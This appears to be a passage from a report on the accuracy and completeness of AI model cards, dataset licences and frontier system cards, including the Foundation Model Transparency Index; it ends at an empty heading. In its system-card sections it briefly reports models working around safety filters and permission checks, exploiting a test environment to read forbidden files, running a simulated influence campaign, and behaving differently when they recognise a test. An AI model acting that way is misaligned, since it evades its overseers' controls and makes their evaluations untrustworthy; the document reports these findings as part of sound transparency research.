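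It is unclear how many of these changes break the law, because courts have not settled when training on a dataset binds the resulting model to the dataset's terms. The duty to respect a model's licence when using it in an application is clearer. The chains also cover a small, unusual part of Hugging Face, because only 7.1% of models there have their training datasets listed in machine-readable form.

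### How a licence error passes from a dataset to a model

Suppose the housing office publishes its repair requests for non-commercial research only. It puts them on GitHub with a data-cleaning script that has the permissive MIT licence.

1. A volunteer copies the requests to Hugging Face, notices the MIT file and selects "MIT" on the dataset card. The card is now wrong.
2. A software company reads the card, trains a model on the requests and releases it under Apache-2.0, another permissive licence. Its model card names the dataset and links to it.
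3. A property firm builds a paid product on the model, after checking both cards.

The company and the firm have both followed the documentation. A program that compares the model's licence with the dataset's would find permissive terms on both and flag no problem. Only someone who checked the office's original page would discover the mistake. Studies that compare labels along a chain therefore miss this kind of error, though they may count some lawful changes as losses.

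The Books3 dataset had a false license label from the start. It contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under an MIT license that the books' owners had never agreed to. Developers trained several well-known language models on it and released them under their own terms, which did not mention the problem. A Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023. In a later case against Anthropic, a US court held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Accurate documentation might not have changed much, because the liability came from the copies and it is unclear whether any developer had relied on the label.

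Popular datasets spread these problems widely. According to Jewitt and colleagues, 1,656 applications use the language tool all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is labelled Apache-2.0. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms. Among the datasets without a licence that were used to train models with one, a tenth accounted for 89.5% of the cases. Correcting a few dozen or a few hundred dataset cards could therefore do more good than asking every model developer to be careful. Some of the gaps may be less serious than they look, because the researchers counted the label "other" as no licence, and a dataset with that label may have proper terms elsewhere.

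### Descriptions of training data

No comparable error rate exists for training data. Stalnaker came closest by checking whether the datasets named in model tags could be found. In 34,159 cases, the named dataset matched nothing public on Hugging Face. Some of these datasets were probably private or hosted elsewhere, while other entries looked like typos or usernames. Another 1,416 entries in the dataset field were model names, and 675 models were listed as their own parent.

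These checks catch only impossible or untraceable answers. If a developer names a real dataset but trained on only half of it, or adds a second dataset and leaves it off the card, every reference on the card can still be traced. An auditor needs the developer's training records to catch either problem.

### Reported scores against new tests

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) examined the 500 most downloaded models for sorting text into positive, negative and neutral. About 60% of the cards had no score, and almost none of the rest identified the test data. The researchers therefore ran the models on public collections of tweets, product reviews and financial news. About 88% of the models with a usable score did worse than their cards had reported. The paper claims that about 88% of developers overstate their model's performance in the card, but the experiment doesn't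 support this, because the developers may have reported accurate scores from different test data.

The study shows that a card's score is a poor guide to how a model performs on other data. When the researchers tried the models on 1,000 Reddit comments, the average F1 score (a measure of correct labelling that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.41, compared with 0.74 on the cards. A buyer would want to know this, but it doesn't show that the cards exaggerate, because a model tuned for product reviews may well do worse on financial news even if the score on its card is exactly right.

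Rerunning a test is a fair check of a published result only if the test and settings are the same. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models from developers, leaderboards and outside testers. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so there was no other result to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%).

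That is a lot of disagreement, but it doesn't show whether anyone was wrong. On a test with 100 questions, six different answers are enough to exceed the limit. Testers may also have worded the questions differently or allowed longer answers. Checking this would require a record of the settings, but 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting. For 180 combinations with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers reported none.

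Official results can be wrong without any dishonesty. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reports a rerun of three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. On one reasoning test, the official record for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, which had scored zero. The rerun produced actual answers and a low but nonzero score. The software that delivered the model's answers probably caused the empty ones. These were leaderboard records, not model cards, but a developer who copied the zero into a comparison table would have repeated the error.

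Such copying is common. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on language models that anyone can download. In 22 of them, developers had taken some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports. Developers reran the rival models under one set of conditions for only eight reports, and only eight reports included any third-party test. A mistaken score can therefore spread from report to report, much as a mistaken licence does.

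### Cards against the model's own files

Typing errors and dead references stay in model cards because they don't break anything, according to Stalnaker. Errors are harder to miss in the configuration file that usually comes with a Hugging Face model and describes its structure. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) points out that the model often fails to load if this file is missing or inconsistent. When that happens, somebody will notice and complain.

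Experienced users know about this difference. In *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, 36 of 52 participants said they checked a model's name by reading its card and other accompanying information. The study describes the configuration file as "the ultimate source of truth", partly because some models have no card. This is evidence about how people check, but the study does not report how often cards contradict configuration files.

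The file covers only part of what a reader needs. It may give the number of layers in the model, but not whether the training data left out older tenants. Sometimes even basic information is unclear. Kadasi and colleagues found that 23% of the sentiment models had outputs such as "Label0", with no indication of whether the label meant positive or negative.

Comparing two copies of a fact doesn't show whether the fact is correct. Stalnaker compared the two places where Hugging Face stores a model's licence and found only 134 mismatches among 760,460 models. But Hugging Face fills in the licence label from the top of the model card, so the close match shows that the copying works, and a wrong licence would appear in both places.

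### How cards go wrong

Many errors begin with text that was true of another model. Someone who compresses a large model to run on a laptop may copy the original card, including its scores, although the compressed version might perform worse. The copied card can then mislead readers even if nobody intended it to. Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family have similar cards and tags, as one would expect from copying. They also found that cards become shorter and contain more template and automatically generated text as models are further removed from the original. A warning on the original model's card may therefore be missing from a later model's card, even if it still applies.

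Other statements were accurate when the developer wrote them. Stalnaker found 596 models that had changed their names, so other cards may still refer to them by names that no longer exist. In 16,477 cases, a developer named a parent model without its owner. Besides the famous "roberta-base", 39 other models had the same name, so a reader could easily follow such a reference to the wrong model. Hugging Face gives every model a permanent identifier, but Stalnaker found no developer who used one to refer to a parent.

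Vague statements are a less obvious problem because a check can't show them to be false. "This model may produce biased output" is true of almost any language model. The licence label "other" is also vague. 5.7% of models had it in 2024, and 27% of the pairings between a model and its training data involved a custom or "other" licence on the data. A study that counts contradictions would rate a card full of such statements as perfectly accurate, even though a precise figure that was slightly wrong would be more useful to readers.

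### Cards written by software

Liang and colleagues found that model-building tools were already writing parts of cards in 2022, including 84.8% of the environmental sections. Software that runs the training can record the time and energy used, which is often better than relying on someone's memory. A language model's task is harder because it must find facts in papers and files and interpret them.

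In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested whether a language model could write accurate cards for 48 popular Hugging Face models. They gave it each model's paper and files, asked for a card in the standard format, and compared the result with the developers' own card, rearranged and checked by hand. Of the 48 generated cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct. The others typically had one inaccurate section. Most mistakes were guesses, or citations that didn't support the text.

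These conditions were favourable because the researchers had chosen models whose existing cards ran to at least 1,000 words, many of them from large organisations. The model's paper mattered most to the quality of the generated card, while configuration files made hardly any difference. A model with no card may have no paper either, so the error rate for such models could be much higher. Because developers' cards were the standard, a generated card could also repeat a developer's exaggeration and still pass.

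Toma and colleagues also had a language model rearrange existing cards into the standard format. This is safer, since the facts are already there, but about 4.5% of the information still went missing, or roughly three of the 69 separate pieces in a typical card.

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) is the larger test, covering 2,541 models and datasets. Ten language models wrote cards using only the research paper for each model or dataset, and three others judged a sample of 500 on a scale from 1 to 5. Average accuracy ranged from 3.32 to 4.51 for model cards and from 3.10 to 4.31 for dataset cards. Dataset cards scored lower partly because papers tend to mention datasets only in passing, with little on privacy or upkeep.

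There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. Language models also wrote the reference cards, and people rated only 100 of them. Two human experts gave that set average scores of 4.48 and 3.67, a gap about two thirds as large as the one between the best and worst models tested. The top-scoring model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, had selected the evidence for the reference cards, and one of the judges was from the same model family, so the comparison may have favoured it. But all ten models tested were small or inexpensive, and today's leading models would probably do better.

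A better model can evidently leave fewer fields blank without making more mistakes, at least when the paper contains the answer. For model cards, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had the highest accuracy score, 4.51, and also filled the most expected fields, 78.6%. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between staying faithful to the source and covering everything, which fits some of the other results. GPT-5-Mini scored 4.32 for accuracy but filled only 21.6% of the fields, while Gemma-3-27B scored 3.96 and filled 73.4%.

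Whether the extra text is useful depends on what readers would do if the section were blank. A reader who finds no entry for training data may ask the developer or choose another model, but a fluent, wrong entry gives them no reason to do either. If the error rate from the 48 models held across 1,000 models without cards, about 460 of the new cards would contain at least one wrong section, and nothing would mark which section was wrong. A mostly correct card is surely better than an empty page for a hobby project, but in a hospital or a housing office, one wrong line on intended use could do more harm than ten blank entries.

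Similarity scores won't catch such a line. The generated cards in Toma and colleagues' test had an average similarity to the originals of about 0.9 out of 1, but "trained on 10,000 hours of speech" is also very similar to "trained on 100,000 hours of speech". A better safeguard is to attach the source passage to every entry and to write "not available" when there isn't one. A person can then check a card in minutes and see which entries to ask the developer about.

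Only people can fill in some parts of the documentation. Winecoff and Bogen note that nobody can work out how a team labelled its data or reviewed its risks by examining the finished system alone, and that such facts are hard to reconstruct later. A language model could count the housing office's 60,000 written requests, but it couldn't discover that the telephone requests were missing unless somebody had written that down.

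## How complete are the system cards of the leading AI companies?

The leading AI companies publish far more than the typical developer on Hugging Face. A current system card can run to more than 200 pages, most of them about what the model can do and how it behaves in tests. Training data usually gets a page or less, and there is little about who uses the model and for what. In the most detailed assessment of openness, 13 leading companies disclosed an average of about 41 of the 100 items researchers looked for. Anthropic and OpenAI published their latest cards with the models or within days of their release, but in 2025 several companies released important models weeks before the documentation, or without it.

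### What fills 200 pages

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, gives an idea of the proportions:

| Part of the card | Pages |
|---|---|
| Introduction, including training data | 3 |
| Catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons | 31 |
| Cyberattack skills and safeguards | 14 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias | 18 |
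| Misuse of the model as an agent, and resistance to hidden instructions | 13 |
| Alignment | 49 |
| Model welfare (whether the model has interests that matter) | 27 |
| Capabilities | 40 |

The rest is a summary, a contents list and appendices. Cards don't always get longer with each model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card for the previous versions, gives that card's length as 319 pages.

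Some of the content is unflattering, and a company that wanted only an advertisement would have left it out. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models and responds badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often. When its own staff used the model, Anthropic caught it working around safety filters and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

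But the company still chooses most of the tests and decides what the results mean. In one test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training planned and ran a simulated influence campaign, and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated people. Those reasons are sensible, but they left a worrying score with no clear consequence.

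Outsiders contribute a small part of the text. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and the sections on external testing take up about eight pages. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, examined whether the model could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. Another outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to access. In the September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives three or four pages to tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and about 28 pages to monitorability, or how easily people can detect bad behaviour by watching the model work. Page counts are a crude measure, though, because one serious finding from an outsider could matter more than many pages of routine results.

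### What the cards leave out

Anthropic describes the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It names its web crawler and says the crawler respects website owners' instructions. It doesn't name any datasets, give the amount of data or break it down by language. A news publisher could learn how to block the crawler in future, but not whether the training data already includes its articles. For the workers who rate and test the model, Anthropic says it uses only platforms that believe in fair pay, but it doesn't give pay rates or countries.

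The card also has no section on how customers use the model, partly because a card published at launch can't describe use that hasn't happened yet. But Anthropic could have described how people used the previous version, or added the information later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has a change log for updates.

Even the long safety sections can omit information that readers need to interpret them. For the next model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic asked experts to complete difficult scientific tasks with the model's help. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Mowshowitz agreed that the model hadn't crossed Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but complained that readers need to know what result would have crossed it.

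The Mythos 5.2 card has also been criticised for its treatment of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic found this awareness seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of its automated behaviour tests, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was candid in disclosing this figure, but it gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the other results in the alignment section are too optimistic, so readers are left unsure how far to trust them.

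Some of the length of system cards may be defensive. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that a lot of material has to be in a system card in case something goes wrong, and that much of it looks as expected, so he skips those parts. A very long card can therefore still be incomplete, and researchers need a list of what a card should contain before they can measure what is missing.

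### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The best-known list of this kind is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that can serve as the basis for many products. For the third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point or nothing:

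- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy;
- 30 "model" indicators cover its design, capabilities, risks, safeguards and release;
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover its use, the company's policies and what happens after release.

Two researchers separately scored every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could object or supply more information.

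The Index scores a company's public disclosures about its main model, wherever they appear, so it isn't a direct measure of system cards. Seven companies wrote reports specially for it and could earn points for facts they had never published before. A developer can earn some points without giving figures. If the housing office trained its model on rented computers and didn't know how much energy they had used, it could earn the energy point by saying so and naming the firm that had the figure. This is fair to small developers, but it means a score of 70 doesn't guarantee 70 useful facts.

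Wan and colleagues invited 23 developers to submit reports, and only seven agreed, half as many as in 2024. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business serving other businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. The researchers themselves wrote reports for six more companies they considered too important to leave out. They searched for the information by hand and with an AI agent, whose findings they checked. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists who wrote each report.

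| Company | Model | Report written by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 |
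| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Researchers | 14 |

The average completeness score for the leading AI companies' system cards is 40.69. One passage of the paper lists Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but the table has different figures, which are consistent with the average. The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba can be calculated from other statistics in the paper.

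Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. This gap exaggerates the difference in openness, because a company can reveal facts that outsiders cannot find. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators based on public information, such as terms of use. On those, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. The companies that wrote reports were probably more open to begin with, but by less than the total scores suggest.

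### What the 13 companies disclosed

Companies are much readier to publish test results than the information that would let someone else check them:

| Disclosure | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
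| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |

The last row matters because a model trained on the test questions may score well without having the skill. Good capability results help sell a product, but Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosing risks may expose a company to lawsuits.

The scores for Anthropic and OpenAI fit the proportions of their cards. Each earned 60% of the points for risks and 80% for safeguards built into the model, but neither earned more than three of the 34 upstream points. The 13 companies averaged only 15% for the properties of the training data, such as its size and languages, and 26% for computing power and its environmental effects. No company gave detailed figures for how much people used its main model. Anthropic did better than most on use because it had published analyses, separate from its system card, of a million conversations and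 of the kinds of work people do with Claude.

IBM earned all 34 upstream points, and across the whole Index it made six disclosures that no other company made. It also published a budget of about $10 million for one of its Granite models, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final training run. This shows that a company can meet nearly every requirement in the Index. It is weaker evidence that Google or OpenAI could do so with as little harm to their business, because rivals have more to gain from details of the most advanced models.

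IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers ask harder questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. But Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored 39, so customers' demands can't fully explain the scores.

### Has disclosure declined?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The researchers changed the test between years, so these figures can't be read as a simple rise and fall. In 2023 they relied on what companies had already published, but in 2024 every company wrote its own report. For 2025, Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from old ones and left nine unchanged. They also made several indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do. The researchers no longer consider it useful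 to learn that a language model is capable of "text generation", so a company must now list the skills it specifically trained the model to have.

The companies in the Index also changed. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell from about 55 to 49, about a third of the 17-point fall in the overall average. Most of the rest comes from the change in companies, since Alibaba, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI had four of the five lowest scores in 2025, and three of them were new to the Index.

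Even among the nine, the changes went in opposite directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while the other four fell by less. Stricter indicators could account for some of these losses, but they can't explain cases in which a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed before:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
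- AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024, along with the computing power and energy used in training, but none of these in 2025.
- Meta described the behaviour it permitted and prohibited for Llama 2, but Wan and colleagues found no similar description for Llama 4.

One of these losses is in the system cards themselves. In the card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained how reviewers and automated systems look for misuse, and how it warns, suspends or bans users who break its rules. In the card for o3, two years later, Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement, mainly that the model can refuse to make an image that may break the rules. OpenAI's cards lost this detail while companies' system cards were covering more and more safety tests.

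The 2025 scores cover models from before the summer of 2025, so they may not reflect the cards of late 2026. Wan and colleagues expected disclosure about training data to improve, because EU law now requires a public summary of that data.

### A second set of scores

Mamirov and colleagues also scored the documentation of 50 models, including those from leading companies, and rated some of them much more favorably than the Index did. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most companies scored below 60%. xAI shares last place in the Index, so the two studies must be measuring different things.

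The results differ partly because the two assessments weight topics differently. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, 15% to data, and 5% to hardware, software and energy. The Index gives about a third of its points to upstream matters, where most companies do badly. The assessments also covered different models. The Index scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed xAI's documentation for the later Grok 4.1, which discusses refusals and dangerous uses at length.

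The scoring method may also affect the results. A program searched the web for text on each topic, and three language models voted on how fully the text covered it. The process cost less than $3 in total. When Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent for a similar job, it often found information people had missed, but it also returned irrelevant text that looked relevant, which experts had to filter out. Scores produced without that step may be too high.

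The method is still useful for finding gaps that many companies share. Tests for deceptive behaviour were worth four marks per model, and the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available marks (74%). They also lost 62% of the marks for tests of hallucination (stating false things as fact) and 58% of those for child safety. Anthropic's September 2026 card covers all three topics, so these gaps are not typical of the longest cards.

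### Late and missing cards

A complete card is of limited use to customers who chose a model before the card was published. Of the 13 companies in the Index, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results when they released their main model. Three cases from 2025 drew particular criticism.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said that the first version was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. The card came out before general availability, so criticism may have sped up a publication that Google had already planned. "Experimental" is a weak excuse for the delay, since members of the public could already use the model.

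OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model, meaning one that advances the limits of what AI can do. The following month, OpenAI opened a web page with safety results for several models, including GPT-4.1, but this was not a full system card. OpenAI's reason for not publishing a card depends on its own definition of a frontier model. A less capable model may still reach millions of people, some of whom may want to know how it handles a conversation about suicide.

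xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and safety researchers at rival companies soon complained publicly that it had no card. The model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Publication followed the criticism here as well, but that order of events doesn't prove that one caused the other.

Meta's model card for Llama 4 includes an estimate of the carbon emissions from training. But according to Wan and colleagues, Meta didn't publish a technical report for the model, though it had published one for Llama 2. A simple count of models with cards would include Llama 4 without showing that readers had lost a large part of the documentation.

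The system cards for the main releases of autumn 2026 seem to have come out more promptly. Anthropic released its latest models on 9 November, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Mowshowitz published a long review of their card two days later. OpenAI dated its GPT-6.2 card 17 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) confirms that the models launched that day.

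However, companies sometimes use a model internally before they launch it. OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 both have a section on use inside the company. Some of the risks in the cards, such as a model working around its restrictions, can also arise during this internal use, before a card is published.

Companies also have to decide when a new version needs a new card. OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Terra in an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October. The addendum has its own sections on data, safety tests and alignment. Publishing an addendum saves OpenAI from repeating itself, but a reader may need to compare the two documents to find out which of the older results still apply.

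### Does being scored change what companies disclose?

The Index offers some evidence that scoring companies leads them to disclose more, at least for a while. In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators each after seeing their draft scores. The average score rose by 9.71 points during this review, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Nearly a quarter of all the points in the final results came from the review.

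Not all of those points reflect new information. A company might have pointed the researchers to a policy they had overlooked, or explained an ambiguous sentence. A few changes came from the researchers themselves, who adjusted scores to treat companies consistently. Wan and colleagues don't separate these cases from those in which a company published facts for the first time.

In the 2024 edition, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. These disclosures earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer about half of their points. Probably because they were asked, several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used, and others clarified that nobody had been paid to create training data for their models.

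Security is one of the best examples of improved disclosure in 2025. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the US government that they would protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they did so. Wan and colleagues found such disclosures from 8 of the 13 companies they assessed, and attribute part of the improvement to the Index. The two studies covered different groups of companies, so we can't tell from these figures exactly how large the Index's effect was.

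All of this is evidence about disclosure. A company that describes its security measures may have had them for years, and telling the Index that no paid workers created the data doesn't change how anyone made the model. To show an effect on development, researchers would need a case in which a company ran a new test, dropped a dataset or tightened its security because of an indicator. Wan and colleagues don't report one. The closest they come is writing, after the 2024 edition, that companies had developed internal processes for preparing their disclosures. Such a process might lead an engineer to look up a fact that nobody had recorded, or it might only add paperwork for the communications team.

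Companies can also learn to write answers that score well. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave them an example of a satisfactory answer for every indicator, and nearly all of IBM's answers followed that format. This made the answers more specific and easier to compare, but part of IBM's rise from 64 to 95 may reflect a better understanding of what earns a point.

The gains don't necessarily last, either. The six companies scored in all three editions all improved in 2024 and fell in 2025, even though they knew they would be scored again. AI21 Labs, which had gained the most, stopped disclosing some figures it had supplied for the 2024 edition, such as energy use. The Index seems to get companies to disclose information about a particular model, but it hasn't yet made them publish the same information for the next one. The fall might have been larger without the Index, but there is no group of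 similar, unscored companies to compare them with.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little reason to aim for a high rank. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished between fourth and ninth place, which fits this explanation. It also fits a simpler one, that these companies can afford to write detailed policies, which earn downstream points, but have the most valuable secrets to protect upstream.

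### Why companies withhold details

Companies increasingly explain why they withhold information, or at least acknowledge that they do. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same explanation, that the information is proprietary and keeping it private protects its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it didn't disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30.

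Google gives the most specific reasons. It argues that details of training data could help someone poison the data by planting harmful material in it. It also argues that figures for computing power, combined with the model's size and design, could help rivals copy its methods and attackers find weaknesses. Google also points out that the industry has no standard way of reporting environmental effects.

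Wan and colleagues accept that some of these pressures are real, and add one that companies have less reason to mention. Copyright owners are suing several developers, and a list of training data could help the owners win. But Wan and colleagues argue that such pressures can't fully explain what companies withhold, because companies in the same industry made very different choices. Writer, which doesn't release its model for download, earned every point for disclosing computing power, while Google earned 11% of them.

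Security also may not justify as much secrecy as companies claim. Anthropic and Google both cite security or secrecy as a reason for withholding other information, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights to earn that point. A company can say that it limits staff access and monitors for theft without revealing details that would help a thief. Google's argument about computing power is harder to dismiss, since a rival could learn something useful from an exact figure.

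Secrecy is a poor explanation for some of the other gaps. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much their test questions overlapped with their training data. Publishing the percentage for each test would reveal very little about how to build the model and would help readers judge the capability scores that nearly every company publishes.

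## Does writing documentation make developers think or act differently?

Writing documentation leads some developers to think about problems in their data or models, but there is little evidence that it changes what they build. In one experiment, three of eight data scientists wrote about ethics when a tool showed them the sections of a model card as they worked, compared with none of the eight who worked without the tool. In another study, developers talked about ethical problems and then left most of them out of the card. Across five studies of how people write documentation, no researcher observed anyone changing a real dataset or model as a result of writing it. Employers seldom reward careful documentation, and many writers don't think about who will read it.

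### Noticing problems

In the model card proposal, Mitchell and colleagues argue that thinking about ethics is worthwhile even when it doesn't lead to a precise solution. They suggest that developers ask whether the model uses sensitive data, whom it might harm and how badly, and which uses are especially risky. If developers can't determine a risk, Mitchell and colleagues say they should write that they considered it and don't know.

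The datasheet questions made some people at a large technology company stop and think. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) asked 14 people on four teams to answer all 51 questions for a dataset they had worked with recently, and interviewed each person before and after the exercise. One software engineer found it thought-provoking and started thinking about other datasets while filling in the form. A project manager liked the idea of people considering such questions even if they couldn't answer them.

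But most of the 14 participants didn't see what the questions had to do with ethics. When they listed the benefits of documentation, they mentioned saving time, training new colleagues and staying out of trouble. They made the connection to harm or fairness only after the interviewer prompted them, sometimes more than once. Five said there were no tasks their dataset shouldn't be used for, and others listed only the uses that company policy or regulations ruled out. One data scientist objected to speculating about how the data might affect people, because anyone could abuse any data, and wanted to list the approved uses instead. Heger and colleagues conclude that the participants cared more about whether they could use a dataset than whether they should.

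Nearly everyone in this study filled out a 15-page Word form about a dataset that already existed, with no guidance on when to answer each question. Gebru and colleagues had different conditions in mind, so Heger and colleagues warn against treating their study as an evaluation of datasheets. It is better evidence of how busy staff respond when a company emails them the questions.

The study also had no comparison group that spent the same time thinking about their datasets without the questions. Karen Boyd's 2021 experiment had a comparison group, but it tested the effect of reading a datasheet rather than writing one.

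### Problems that never reach the card

Developers may notice far more than they write down. In *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models* (2024), Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues asked eight people with machine learning experience to fill in a model card for an imaginary system that would either assess loan applicants or score university applicants. The participants thought aloud as they wrote, and an interviewer then asked them about the card. The researchers published a first version of the study, *Using model cards for ethical reflection*, in 2022.

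The researchers found more than 110 passages that touched on ethical issues in participants' speech and 31 in their writing. Participants mentioned possible bad consequences 14 times in speech and only twice in writing. They sometimes wrote about choices they considered ethical, but never about choices they considered unethical.

People say more than they write, and some of the spoken remarks came from the interview, in which the researcher asked directly about people the system might affect. The kinds of remark missing from the cards are therefore more informative than the difference in totals. While listing the data for the loan system, one participant said, "Then I can be a little unethical and ask for the address." The card mentioned that the model might find a false link between address and income, but did not describe using addresses as an ethical problem.

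Another participant decided that using an applicant's age was unfair and said she had removed it, but the card still listed age as a variable. She also wrote in the card that the model would treat all clients equally and consider only economic factors. Her reflection seems to have been genuine, but it made the card less accurate. Someone who read only the ethics section would have thought the system ignored age, when a developer building it from the card would probably have included it.

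When asked at the end, the participants said they hadn't left out anything relevant. Nunes and colleagues suggest that they may have thought the card was the wrong place for such remarks, or felt reluctant to commit themselves in writing. The participants usually said "I" when they spoke about their decisions, but in the card they mostly wrote as though the model had made those decisions. People in a company could be even more reluctant to commit themselves, because a lawyer might later read the card.

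This makes published cards harder to interpret. Some developers whose Hugging Face cards had no section on ethics may have thought about ethics without writing about it, so a missing section doesn't show that the developer never considered the subject.

We also can't tell how much of the participants' thinking came from the card. Before starting, they all read a summary of four principles from medical ethics, and most were already interested in the subject. All but one wanted to limit the system's power to make decisions by itself, usually by having a person check its output. They might have wanted that without a model card, and this analysis had no group working without one to compare them with. Nunes and colleagues conclude that the card in its original form doesn't seem to be enough to produce deeper ethical reflection, even alongside the principles.

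### Discussing trade-offs

Filling in a card with other people could have a different effect, because they have to explain their preferences to each other. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Model Card Authoring Toolkit* with members of Wikipedia communities who were considering models that review edits. A model that catches more vandalism, for instance, may also flag more honest mistakes by newcomers, and no single setting is right for every community.

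Shen and colleagues report that the toolkit helped people understand these trade-offs, discuss them and reach informed decisions together. This is some of the more encouraging evidence on reflection, and it covers people affected by the model as well as those who build it. But a better-informed decision doesn't necessarily change the model. According to Nunes and colleagues, the toolkit produces simple cards for deliberation and doesn't include the original model card's treatment of ethics.

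Nunes and colleagues also describe an earlier classroom exercise by Shen and others, in which students discussed a model using cards about its performance, the people it might affect and a checklist of concerns. The students considered views other than their own and thought of affected groups that the researchers hadn't included. The structured discussion may have helped more than the cards, so a team that gave one engineer the same cards to fill in alone might not get the same benefit.

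### The DocML experiment

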